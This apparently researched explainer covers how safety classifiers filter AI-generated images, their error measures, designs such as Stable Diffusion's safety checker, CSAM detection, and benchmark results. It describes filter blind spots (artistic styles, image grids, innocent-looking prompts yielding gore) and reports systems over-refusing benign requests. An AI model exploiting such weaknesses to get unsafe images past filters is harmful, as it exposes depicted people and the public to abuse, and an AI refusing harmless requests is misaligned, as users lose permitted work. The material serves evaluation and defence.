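# Errors of image classifiers used as safety filters on AI-generated images

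## What does an output classifier do, and what counts as an error?

An output classifier is a model that examines a finished AI-generated image and decides whether to show it to the person who requested it. Companies that offer image generation, such as OpenAI and Google, run one as the last step before displaying an image. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, also includes one, called the safety checker. These classifiers usually target sexual content, labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), though many policies also cover violence, hate and pictures of real people.

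A classifier makes an error when it withholds a harmless image or lets an unsafe one through. It is hard to tell how often each error happens, partly because researchers have tested these models variously on ordinary photographs, user uploads and AI-generated images. An error rate measured on one kind of image may not hold for another.

### From request to result

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version of that generator occasionally produced sexually suggestive pictures when a user asked for someone enjoying a picnic in a park, a request with nothing suggestive in its wording.

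OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a design in which safety classifiers first check the request and refuse it if it violates policy. The picnic request would presumably pass. The generator then makes the picture, and a separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, examines it. The user sees the picture only if that model finds no violation.

Systems respond to a blocked image in different ways. Stable Diffusion's safety checker returns a blacked-out image, as Leu, Nakashima and Garcia describe in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024). Google Cloud sends developers a reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY, with separate codes for blocked prompts and blocked images. A request for several images may also return fewer than the user asked for, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. When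 DALL·E 3's classifier detected a suggestive image, the system sent the prompt back to the generator with a flag that steered the next attempt away from such content.

Why wait for the picture at all, when checking the words is possible before any image exists? Mainly because a harmless prompt can yield an unsafe image. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, gave this a name and a definition. If H measures how harmful a prompt t or an image i is, harm amplification occurs when

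H(i) > H(t) + τ

where τ is a margin that whoever runs the system must choose. Working with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and no filters, they got a blood-spattered image from a prompt about a person venting frustration. The prompt "black gay man" gave a shirtless figure. Changing the word for sexual orientation made the result markedly less sexualised, while changing the word for race made little difference. Newer systems have not outgrown the problem. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, got disturbing pictures from both products with a request that named nothing unsafe.

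A prompt is often a poor indicator of what the image shows. Prompts flagged as unsafe can also produce safe images, as OpenAI found when it first labelled the training images for its DALL·E 3 classifier by whether their prompts looked unsafe.

In a 2026 OpenAI test, ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its faster "instant" mode generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke policy. The prompt check had passed the requests behind 156 of those 685. The image check, which comes last, caught 129 of the 156, and the other 27 would have reached the user. The prompts were far more hostile than ordinary traffic, so these counts are a poor guide to how many bad images a typical user would see.

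### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most output classifiers produce a score for each image, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the image is unsafe. The system compares the score with a threshold. Leu and colleagues write the rule as

y(I) = 1 if C(I) > th, and 0 otherwise

where C(I) is the score of image I, th is the threshold, and y = 1 means that the classifier calls the image NSFW. Two of the three classifiers in their audit used a threshold of 0.7, so an image scoring 0.69 would pass and one scoring 0.71 would not. Some services send images above the threshold to a human reviewer instead of blocking them outright, and Google Cloud lets developers choose how aggressively Imagen filters.

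An image can get a high score because it is likely to be harmful, even if the harm would be minor. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate scores for the probability and severity of harm in model responses in general, and a response can score low on one and high on the other. The usual error measures ignore severity and count a mildly suggestive picture and a grave violation as one unsafe image each.

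Identifying a filter's errors also requires a more reliable judgement to compare its decisions with. Hao and colleagues asked five or six trained raters about each image. OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements by an AI grader. Leu and colleagues used collections of photographs that contained no NSFW images, so every flag counted as a mistake. What counts as an error depends on the provider's policy too. If the policy forbids all nudity, the filter is correct to block a medical illustration that shows a naked body, even if the user dislikes the decision.

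Comparing a classifier's decision with a reference judgement gives one of four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a service checks 1,000,000 generated images, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unsafe, and its classifier blocks 90% of the unsafe images and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Classifier blocks it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe image** | True positive (TP): 4,500 | False negative (FN): 500 |
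| **Harmless image** | False positive (FP): 19,900 | True negative (TN): 975,100 |

The standard measures are all ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all images that are unsafe | (TP + FN) / all images | 0.5% |
| Recall | Share of unsafe images that the classifier catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False negative rate | Share of unsafe images that it misses | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | 10% |
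| False positive rate | Share of harmless images that it blocks | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% |
| Precision | Share of blocked images that really are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 18.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.31 |

When unsafe images are rare, most of the images a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if the classifier seems accurate. For example, if 5,000 of a million generated images are unsafe, a classifier that blocks 90% of unsafe images and 2% of harmless ones would block 24,400 images, of which 19,900 are harmless. Anyone reviewing the blocked images by hand would see more than four harmless images for every unsafe one.

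Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would hide this. It is 98% here, but a classifier that never blocked anything would score 99.5%, because almost every image is harmless. That classifier would also have a false positive rate of zero, which is why Leu and colleagues warn that a low false positive rate is not a strength if it comes from letting unsafe images pass. They could not check for this because they lacked a properly labelled set of NSFW images on which to count misses.

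F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which hides whether a classifier's errors are mostly false alarms or misses. Hao and colleagues compared several automatic methods for detecting harm amplification in generated images. For sexual content, one method had a precision of 0.864 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 of 0.920. For violence, the same method had a precision of 0.460 and a recall of 0.831, while another method had 0.708 and 0.554. Their F1 scores for violence are close, at 0.592 and 0.622, but the first method raises many false alarms and the second misses nearly half of the real cases, so someone choosing between them would want to see precision and recall separately.

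### How the base rate changes precision

Recall looks only at unsafe images, and the false positive rate only at harmless ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on how many of each there are. If π is the base rate,

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

In the next table, the classifier still has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and only the images that reach it change.

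| Base rate | Unsafe images caught, per million | Unsafe images missed | Harmless images blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 18.4% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 83.3% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |

A precision figure from a test set in which half of the images are unsafe is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in a product where one image in two hundred is unsafe. When unsafe images are rare, better recall barely improves precision. In the worked example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 18% to 20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 31%.

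Real base rates vary widely and can change quickly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of a sample of 20,000 images from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, showed people in minimal attire in the last week of December 2025. By mid-January the share on X had fallen below 10%, after X had apparently added safeguards. Minimal attire doesn't necessarily violate policy, but if a filter had to catch it, the precision of the classifier in the table would have fallen from about 98% to 83% or less in two weeks, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

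The generator also affects the base rate. OpenAI ran the same hostile prompts through the instant and "thinking" modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Thinking mode tends to turn a bad request into a safe picture, and 6.7% of its images broke policy, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. The image check's recall was also lower in thinking mode, at 76.9% compared with 87.3%, plausibly because the remaining violations are less obvious. The table holds recall fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate, but in practice the two may change together.

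False positive rates are no more stable, because a classifier is more likely to flag some harmless images than others. One classifier in the audit by Leu and colleagues flagged only 1 of 11,685 photographs without people, but 7.5% of a set of web photographs with people.

### Frequency, cost and who is affected

People who call a filter "too strict" or "too lax" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that it makes one type of error more often than the other, that one type does more damage, or that the errors mostly affect certain people.

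Which error is more common depends on the share of images that are unsafe as well as on the error rates. In the worked example, the false negative rate (10%) is five times the false positive rate (2%), yet wrongly blocked images outnumber missed ones by about 40 to 1 because there are so many more harmless images. With those two rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than one image in six is unsafe. In published results, misses outnumber false alarms exactly when recall is lower than precision. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that pattern, with high precision and low recall, for moderation tools run on generated images that people had labelled. The images came largely from prompts written to be harmful, and a high share of unsafe images raises precision, so in everyday use the tools might produce far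 more false alarms for each unsafe image they catch. The high share of unsafe images does not as easily explain the low recall.

A false positive first harms the user, who loses a harmless picture, often without learning why. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured such refusals across leading image systems of the time, using prompts that sounded risky but were benign. The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused 88% of the benign prompts involving individual privacy. Systems that were better at avoiding harmful output also tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.898). The study is weak evidence against output classifiers in particular, because it tested whole systems, including their prompt filters, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which the researchers ran with a safety checker on its output, refused almost nothing.

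Some false positives could do much more harm than blocking a picture. When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in uploads or requests, it always reports it to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and immediately bans the account. If a CSAM flag were wrong and nobody caught the mistake, an innocent user could lose their account and be reported for a serious crime.

A false negative can also hurt a user who asked for a picnic and got something sexual. If the user wanted the unsafe image, the harm may fall on the person pictured, who took no part in the exchange and may not know that the image exists. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over a few days, some 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65% when it counted men and children too.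 Other unsafe images show no particular person but may endanger the public. OpenAI had an expert in biological weapons examine images from ChatGPT Images 2.0, and in a few cases the expert judged them accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous.

The more common type of error can therefore do less total harm. In the worked example, the 500 missed images do more total harm than the 19,900 wrongly blocked ones if an average miss is more than about 40 times as bad as an average wrongful block. That seems doubtful if the missed images show something like a suggestive picnic, but it is easy to believe if they are sexual images of a real person who never consented.

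Neither the number of errors nor their seriousness shows whether they fall evenly across groups. Suppose that half of the 995,000 harmless images show women and half show men, and that the classifier blocks 3% of the women's images and 1% of the men's. It then wrongly blocks 14,925 images of women and 4,975 of men, the same total of 19,900. The overall false positive rate is still 2% and precision is still 18%, so neither figure reveals the gap. Finding it requires computing the false positive rate separately for each perceived group, which someone judges by looking at the image. Leu and colleagues did this with photographs, and all three of their classifiers wrongly flagged images of women more often than images of men.

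Equal error rates can still leave a question of fairness, because the chance that a blocked image is harmless also depends on how common unsafe images are. In the generated images that Hao and colleagues studied, sexual harm amplification was significantly more common for perceived women than for perceived men, which suggests that the base rate of unsafe images can differ by sex. Suppose 0.9% of images of women and 0.1% of images of men are unsafe, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate for both. Harmless images of women and men are then equally likely to be blocked, but 29% of the blocked images of women are unsafe, compared with only 4% of the blocked images of men, so a block is more likely to be a mistake when the image shows a man.

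## How does a classifier decide that an image is unsafe?

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about three million. An output classifier turns these numbers into a score or a yes-or-no answer. Most classifiers do this in two stages. First, an image encoder condenses the numbers into a much shorter list, called an embedding, that roughly captures what the picture contains. Then a second component, often very small, turns the embedding into the score or answer.

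In the main designs, a classifier learns what counts as unsafe from labelled pictures, compares the image with a few stored words, or applies a written policy. The choice of design largely determines which mistakes the classifier tends to make.

### Networks trained on labelled images

A convolutional neural network can learn the whole task from examples, including how to encode the image. NudeNet, a free nudity detector that researchers often run on generated images, works this way. So does NSFW-CNN, one of the three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited.

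The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a strong response where the pixels under it match its pattern. Filters in the first layers typically pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures and then into shapes such as faces or limbs. The last layer produces a score s between 0 and 1. In training, each image comes with a label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

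L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

For an unsafe image, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

The network learns whatever visual patterns separate the two groups of training images, without being given a definition of nudity. If the unsafe group contains much more bare skin, the network learns to use skin as a clue and may give a harmless picture of a swimmer a high score. It also learns from errors in the labels. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that NudeNet was trained on about 160,000 images labelled by software.

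Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand, some from the web and some AI-generated. NudeNet, which was trained only on real-world images, did worse on the generated ones. Many of the generated images missed by NudeNet and two similar classifiers showed nudity in an artistic style. Some of these misses are debatable, because the researchers call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe when it appears as art. Their policy made no exception for style, so a provider with a looser policy would count fewer errors.

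NudeNet also can't detect unsafe content outside its training labels. A low score means only that the picture doesn't resemble the sexual images in its training set, so a picture of a massacre could score low.

### Small classifiers on top of CLIP

Training a network from scratch takes many labelled images. Most newer classifiers avoid this by reusing the image encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of a dog photograph is close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog".

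A developer can leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train only a small component on top of it, called a head. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each number in the image's embedding v by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = σ(w · v + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the embedding has 768 numbers, a common size for CLIP, the head has only 769 parameters.

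This is why MultiHeaded, a classifier from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, could be trained on only 800 images, all of them AI-generated. It puts five linear heads on one embedding, so each image gets a separate answer for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes huge collections of web images for training AI, built a classifier with a slightly larger head and trained it on real-world images from one of those collections. LAION's classifier mainly detects nudity and sexual content.

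The choice of training images seems to matter a lot. On sexual content, Qu and colleagues found that the F1 score of LAION's classifier fell from 0.783 on real-world images to 0.678 on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded's rose from 0.692 to 0.815. The two classifiers also differ in their heads and labels, so training images may not explain all of this difference. Most of the generated test images came from Stable Diffusion, which also generated some of MultiHeaded's training images, so MultiHeaded might do worse on images from other generators.

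Any classifier of this type can use only the information that CLIP's embedding retains. If a harmless picture and an unsafe one have nearly the same embedding, no choice of weights can separate them. That seems most likely when the unsafe element is a small detail, or when the two pictures differ mainly in context, as a medical illustration and a sexual image might. CLIP also learned whatever associations internet captions contain between certain kinds of people and certain kinds of content, and a head can learn these too without anyone intending it.

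Q16, another CLIP-based classifier, uses the text encoder as well. Its developers began with two plain sentences, roughly "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", and converted them into embeddings, which can be written p₊ and p₋. Training then adjusted the numbers in both embeddings until images with positive labels were closer to p₊ and images with negative labels closer to p₋. The results, called soft prompts, no longer correspond to any actual sentence. Q16 judges a new image negative if

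cos(v, p₋) > cos(v, p₊), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Here cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If p₊ and p₋ are first scaled to length one, the rule is equivalent to checking whether v · (p₋ − p₊) is above zero. Q16 is therefore mathematically a linear head too, although its weights were initialized from words.

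Q16's training images came from a set of 2,941 real-world images that people had rated for how moral or immoral their content seemed. Its developers used only the images with clearly high or clearly low ratings, so it was not trained on borderline ones, which are the hardest to judge under a content policy.

Q16's criteria also differ from those of a typical policy. Its training images covered themes such as harm, inequality and deception, so it may flag a picture of a bombed street that a provider would allow. Qu and colleagues, however, treated sexual content as outside Q16's scope. For this reason, researchers often pair it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either classifier flags it.

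### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The safety checker also compares an image with text embeddings from CLIP, but its developers skipped the step of tuning those embeddings on labelled pictures. They chose a list of concepts, computed an embedding for each one and set the thresholds by hand. The code is public, and Bumblebee, an open-source library that includes a version of it, lays out the calculation:

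1. CLIP's image encoder converts the finished picture into an embedding v.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and 20 stored embeddings. Of these, 17 represent unsafe concepts and 3 represent "special care" concepts. Each concept has its own threshold.
3. If the similarity to any special care concept is above that concept's threshold, an adjustment a is set to 0.01. Otherwise a is 0.
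4. For each unsafe concept k, with embedding cₖ and threshold tₖ, the checker computes scoreₖ = cos(v, cₖ) − tₖ + a.
5. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the checker labels the image unsafe. Stable Diffusion then turns every pixel black and suggests that the user try a different prompt or random seed.

Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A special care concept therefore makes the checker stricter about the other concepts, but it can't block an image by itself.

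The following example uses invented numbers and only three concepts: one special care concept, S, and two unsafe ones, A and B.

| | Threshold | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to S | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 0.250 |
| Adjustment a | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Similarity to A | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Similarity to B | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Score for A | | −0.005 | +0.005 | −0.040 |
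| Score for B | | −0.020 | −0.010 | −0.060 |
| **Result** | | Shown | Blacked out | Shown |

Images 1 and 2 are equally close to both unsafe concepts. Only image 2 goes black, because it is also close enough to S to trigger the adjustment. Image 3 is closer still to S, but it passes because it isn't near any concept on the unsafe list.

This design makes the filter easy to extend, since a new concept needs only some words and a threshold. But each added concept can also block more harmless images. If each of the 17 concepts independently flagged 0.2% of harmless images, the checker would block 1 − 0.998¹⁷, or just over 3%, of them. The real concepts overlap, so their errors would tend to fall on the same images and the total would be lower.

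Similarity to a concept also matches only loosely what a policy forbids. The stored concepts include "nude" and "sex", according to Qu and colleagues. A picture in which nobody is undressed can still be near those words in CLIP's space because similar pictures often appeared online with sexual captions. The checker also misses whole categories of harm. Its concepts are about sexual content, so none of them covers the blood-spattered image that Hao and colleagues got from a prompt about frustration.

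The checker stores its concepts as lists of numbers and returns only a yes or no, so a user whose landscape image is mistakenly blacked out can't tell which concept the checker matched it to.

### Models that apply a written policy

All of these classifiers apply a definition of "unsafe" that is set in advance. If the provider changes its policy, someone has to relabel images or choose new concepts and thresholds. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and outputs text, can instead receive the policy with each image.

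LLaVA, an open model of this kind, passes the image through CLIP's image encoder and feeds the result, together with the written instruction, to a language model that generates the answer. The language model can use what it learned from text, such as what a symbol means or why a gesture is insulting. A head with 769 numbers can hardly do this.

Qu and colleagues turned LLaVA and two other vision-language models into classifiers by asking about each image three times. They first asked only whether the image was safe or unsafe. The second time, they included the definition of the relevant category, such as hate, and the third time they also told the model to set aside its own definition of unsafe. Because the answers were sometimes long sentences, a separate language model sorted them into safe, unsafe or uncertain, and the majority of the three decided the result. If a model refused to answer,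 the researchers counted the image as unsafe, reasoning that it had triggered the model's own safeguards.

The wording affected how well GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, classified the images. Its overall F1 score was 0.61 with the bare question, 0.68 with the definitions and 0.71 with the third instruction. A vision-language model evidently has a built-in standard for "unsafe" that a written policy only partly replaces. The model can also apply the policy too broadly. On hateful content, GPT-4V missed fewer unsafe images than Q16 but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. Both missed 58 hateful images, some of which contained neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

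GPT-4V is also slow and expensive. In that study, it took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, a million images would have cost $20,000.

Some smaller models specialise in moderation. Google's ShieldGemma 2, publicly downloadable since 2025, has about 4 billion parameters and checks images for sexual content, violence and dangerous content. It outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether an image violates a written policy, and the probability it assigns to "yes" serves as the score. A developer can set a threshold for this score, as with a convolutional network. Qu and colleagues built a similar tool, PerspectiveVision, by training LLaVA further on their own labelled images, including many AI-generated ones because most older classifiers had never been trained on any.

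The final image check in ChatGPT is a larger model of this general type. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the model also screens the text and images that go into the generator, and it reasons about the prompt's intent as well as content policies. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how much intent counts when the model checks the finished image, or whether the model produces a score.

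Intent could matter a good deal, because some of the facts that make an image harmful aren't in the image. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini may show someone who doesn't exist, or a real person whose photograph the user uploaded without her consent. A classifier that receives only the finished picture can't reliably tell which. OpenAI's system also analyses uploaded images and prompts together to look for malicious edits, so it might catch the second case.

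OpenAI has published more about how it trains a related internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company gave the model policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for consistent judgements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. This training lets OpenAI change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI probably trained the image monitor in a similar way.

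This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledged two limits in its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable, text-only model based on Safety Reasoner. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model, and the model can be slow and expensive to run. Both limits could plausibly apply to images too, although the report's evidence comes from text. A provider with a stable, narrow policy may be better off with an ordinary trained classifier.

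### Two designs for detecting child sexual abuse material

A nudity detector can't identify CSAM by itself, because it doesn't distinguish children from adults. General benchmarks don't measure how well a classifier detects CSAM. Possessing the material is a crime in most countries, and Qu and colleagues excluded it from their test set. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Build with child safety in mind*, warns that the company's general moderation tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. The tool has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category works only on text.

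Companies use hash matching to find images that investigators have already identified. Software computes a digital fingerprint of a picture and checks it against a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. This works well for uploads of old material, and some lists now include AI-generated images. But a newly generated picture will almost never be on a list, so checking a generator's output requires a classifier that can judge new images.

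*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to build a CSAM classifier. The direct way is to train it on confirmed CSAM. Ordinary developers can't legally hold such images, so they need to work with an organisation that can, such as NCMEC. OpenAI did this for a classifier it released in November 2026. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

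The other way avoids abuse images altogether. A developer combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flags a picture if it appears to show both nudity and a minor. If N(I) is the nudity score of image I and A(I) is the estimated age of the person in it, the rule is roughly

flag I if N(I) > t and A(I) < 18

where t is the nudity threshold. Both parts have to work for the system to catch anything. If the nudity detector catches 90% of abuse images and the age estimator correctly identifies the child in 90% of those, the combination catches only 81%.

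The combined system also misses abuse that doesn't fit its two signals. François and colleagues give the examples of images without explicit nudity and images in which the child's face isn't visible. A model trained on real cases can learn other indicators and catch some of these. The combined system probably also wrongly flags family photographs of toddlers in the bath and nude images of adults who look young, since these meet both conditions. AI-generated people pose a further problem because they have no true age, so the age estimator can only judge how old they look.

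Directly trained classifiers also miss some images, and which ones they miss depends on the cases in their training data. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built on other collections, such as the UK's national database of abuse images, to perform differently from OpenAI's. A model trained mostly on photographs might also perform poorly on generated images. OpenAI's classifier covers AI-generated material and has a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators work out whether there is a real child to find. OpenAI described it as the first widely available classifier with such a signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

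François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM in April 2026. Among those that platforms disclosed, the classifiers from Google and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, were by far the most common. Google's tool assigns each image a priority for human review, and a higher priority means the image is more likely to be CSAM. OpenAI has run Thorn's classifier on images that users upload, and Thorn also markets it to AI companies for checking training data and generated images.

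Companies that buy these tools typically can't find out which of the two designs a vendor uses, according to François and colleagues. Buyers therefore don't know whether to expect trouble with hidden faces or with material unlike past cases, so they can't easily decide which images to send to human reviewers.

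## How often do classifiers disagree with human judges?

Researchers measure a classifier's errors by asking people to label a set of images and counting how often the classifier disagrees with them. In published tests, the better classifiers usually match human judgements on sexual images but do much worse on hateful ones. The results also depend heavily on which images researchers chose and who labelled them, so no single error rate describes image filters in general.

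### UnsafeBench

UnsafeBench (Qu et al., 2024) is the broadest early test. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the images to test new classifiers.

The team took eleven categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They turned these into 158 search phrases and searched two collections, one of real-world images from the web and one of AI-generated images that users had shared. Two researchers labelled each result as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled any they disagreed on. That left 10,146 usable images, of which 4,048 (40%) were unsafe. Since even the safe images came from searches for unsafe content, many are probably borderline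 and harder to classify than an ordinary landscape.

Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
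| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's classifier | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

The safety checker nearly matched GPT-4V on real-world images, but its F1 score fell from 0.833 on those to 0.727 on AI-generated images, the kind Stable Diffusion uses it to filter. F1 doesn't show whether the checker missed more unsafe images or flagged more harmless ones. Part of the drop could also come from a different share of unsafe images in the two collections, since that share affects F1.

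Qu and colleagues found many grids of small pictures and many images in an artistic style among the AI-generated images that the safety checker, LAION's classifier and NudeNet got wrong. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real-world sexual and violent images that NudeNet, LAION's classifier or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each one into an oil painting at six strengths, and also made grid versions in three sizes. After discarding images whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations.

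The classifiers generally got fewer images right as the artistic style became stronger or the grid became larger. This supports the explanation, but 17 originals is a small sample. The classifiers had also got every original right, so no alteration could have raised their scores.

Hateful images were much harder to classify. Q16 had the best F1 score, 0.533, followed by GPT-4V with 0.423. Both scored far lower on AI-generated images than on real-world ones (0.336 versus 0.641 for Q16, and 0.254 versus 0.556 for GPT-4V). Across both kinds of image combined, the two classifiers had very different error rates.

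| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Q16** | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| **GPT-4V** | 42.5% | 14.4% |

Qu and colleagues suggest that misses may matter more to a provider than false alarms, which would favour GPT-4V. But GPT-4V would also block many harmless images. The F1 scores and error rates are consistent with about 16% of the images in this category being hateful. If so, only about 44% of the images that Q16 flagged were hateful, and about 28% of those that GPT-4V flagged.

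### Adversarial Nibbler

Unsafe images can also come from prompts that look innocent. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to find such prompts for DALL·E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. For example, a request for a horse sleeping in ketchup can produce what looks like a dead horse in blood.

Participants submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Five professional raters trained in safety annotation judged each pair, and the researchers counted an image as safe only if at least three raters called it safe. By that rule, about 70% of the images were unsafe.

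The researchers compared these labels with two automatic systems. One was Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The other combined seven closed-source classifiers and flagged an image if any of them put the probability of harm above 50%. The rates below are calculated from the counts Quaye and colleagues published.

| | Safety checker | Seven classifiers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 86% |
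| False positive rate | 4% | 13% |
| Precision | 96% | 94% |

The safety checker's recall is low partly because it mainly targets sexual content, and the images also included violence and hate. But it also missed many sexually explicit images. It flagged about 450 images in total, while at least two raters had marked about 800 as sexually explicit. Even if all 450 were among those 800, the checker would have caught at most 56% of them.

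Quaye and colleagues reported results by type of harm only for the seven classifiers combined. Together, the classifiers caught 99.5% of the unsafe sexual images and 58.8% of the unsafe violent ones. They also caught 4 of 17 images with stereotypes and 3 of 10 with hate, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates. A provider relying on a similar system would probably need a better detector for violence.

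These images might be harder to classify than typical unsafe ones. Participants submitted them because a generator had failed, and the generators had some safety filtering, which may have already removed the obvious cases.

### Newer tests

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers before choosing one for a larger study. Two people labelled 400 AI-generated images as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. The safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images. MultiHeaded, which the researchers call Unsafe Diffusion after the project that produced it, agreed on 73.5%. OpenAI's Moderation API, a general tool for developers, agreed on 89.2%.

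With 400 images, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 to 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But the agreement rate counts misses and false alarms together, and it depends on the mix of images. If 59% of the sample was safe, a filter that never blocked anything would have agreed with the judges as often as the safety checker did. The labels also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images, most of which the safety checker isn't designed to catch. The study is good evidence that the safety checker is a poor general filter, but not that it is equally poor at detecting nudity.

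Newer classifiers don't always do better than older ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists an overall F1 score of 0.473 on UnsafeBench for Google's ShieldGemma 2. GPT-4V had scored 0.709 on the full benchmark two years earlier. The researchers' own model, SafeGuard-VL, scored 0.722 overall. It scored 0.890 on sexual content but 0.506 on hate, slightly below Q16's hate score in 2024.

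Other results on the same benchmark vary even more. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) list scores from 0.071 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 to 0.641 for the larger of two models they trained. About 40% of the test set is unsafe, so a score as low as Llama Guard 4's means the model missed at least nine in ten of the unsafe images. Someone choosing a filter would therefore learn little from knowing that it is recent or that a large company made it.

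Song and colleagues also tested whether models can apply different policies to the same picture. For example, a medical education service may allow nudity in a medical picture, while a strict family service blocks all nudity. Their benchmark combines 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 test cases. Almost every image should be blocked in some cases and allowed in others.

| | Accuracy | Correct on both sides of a policy change |
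|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | not measured |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better than a model that called every image safe, which would be right about half the time. The last column covers pairs of cases in which the same image is judged under two policies that require opposite answers. A model that flags every risky-looking image gets one case in each pair wrong.

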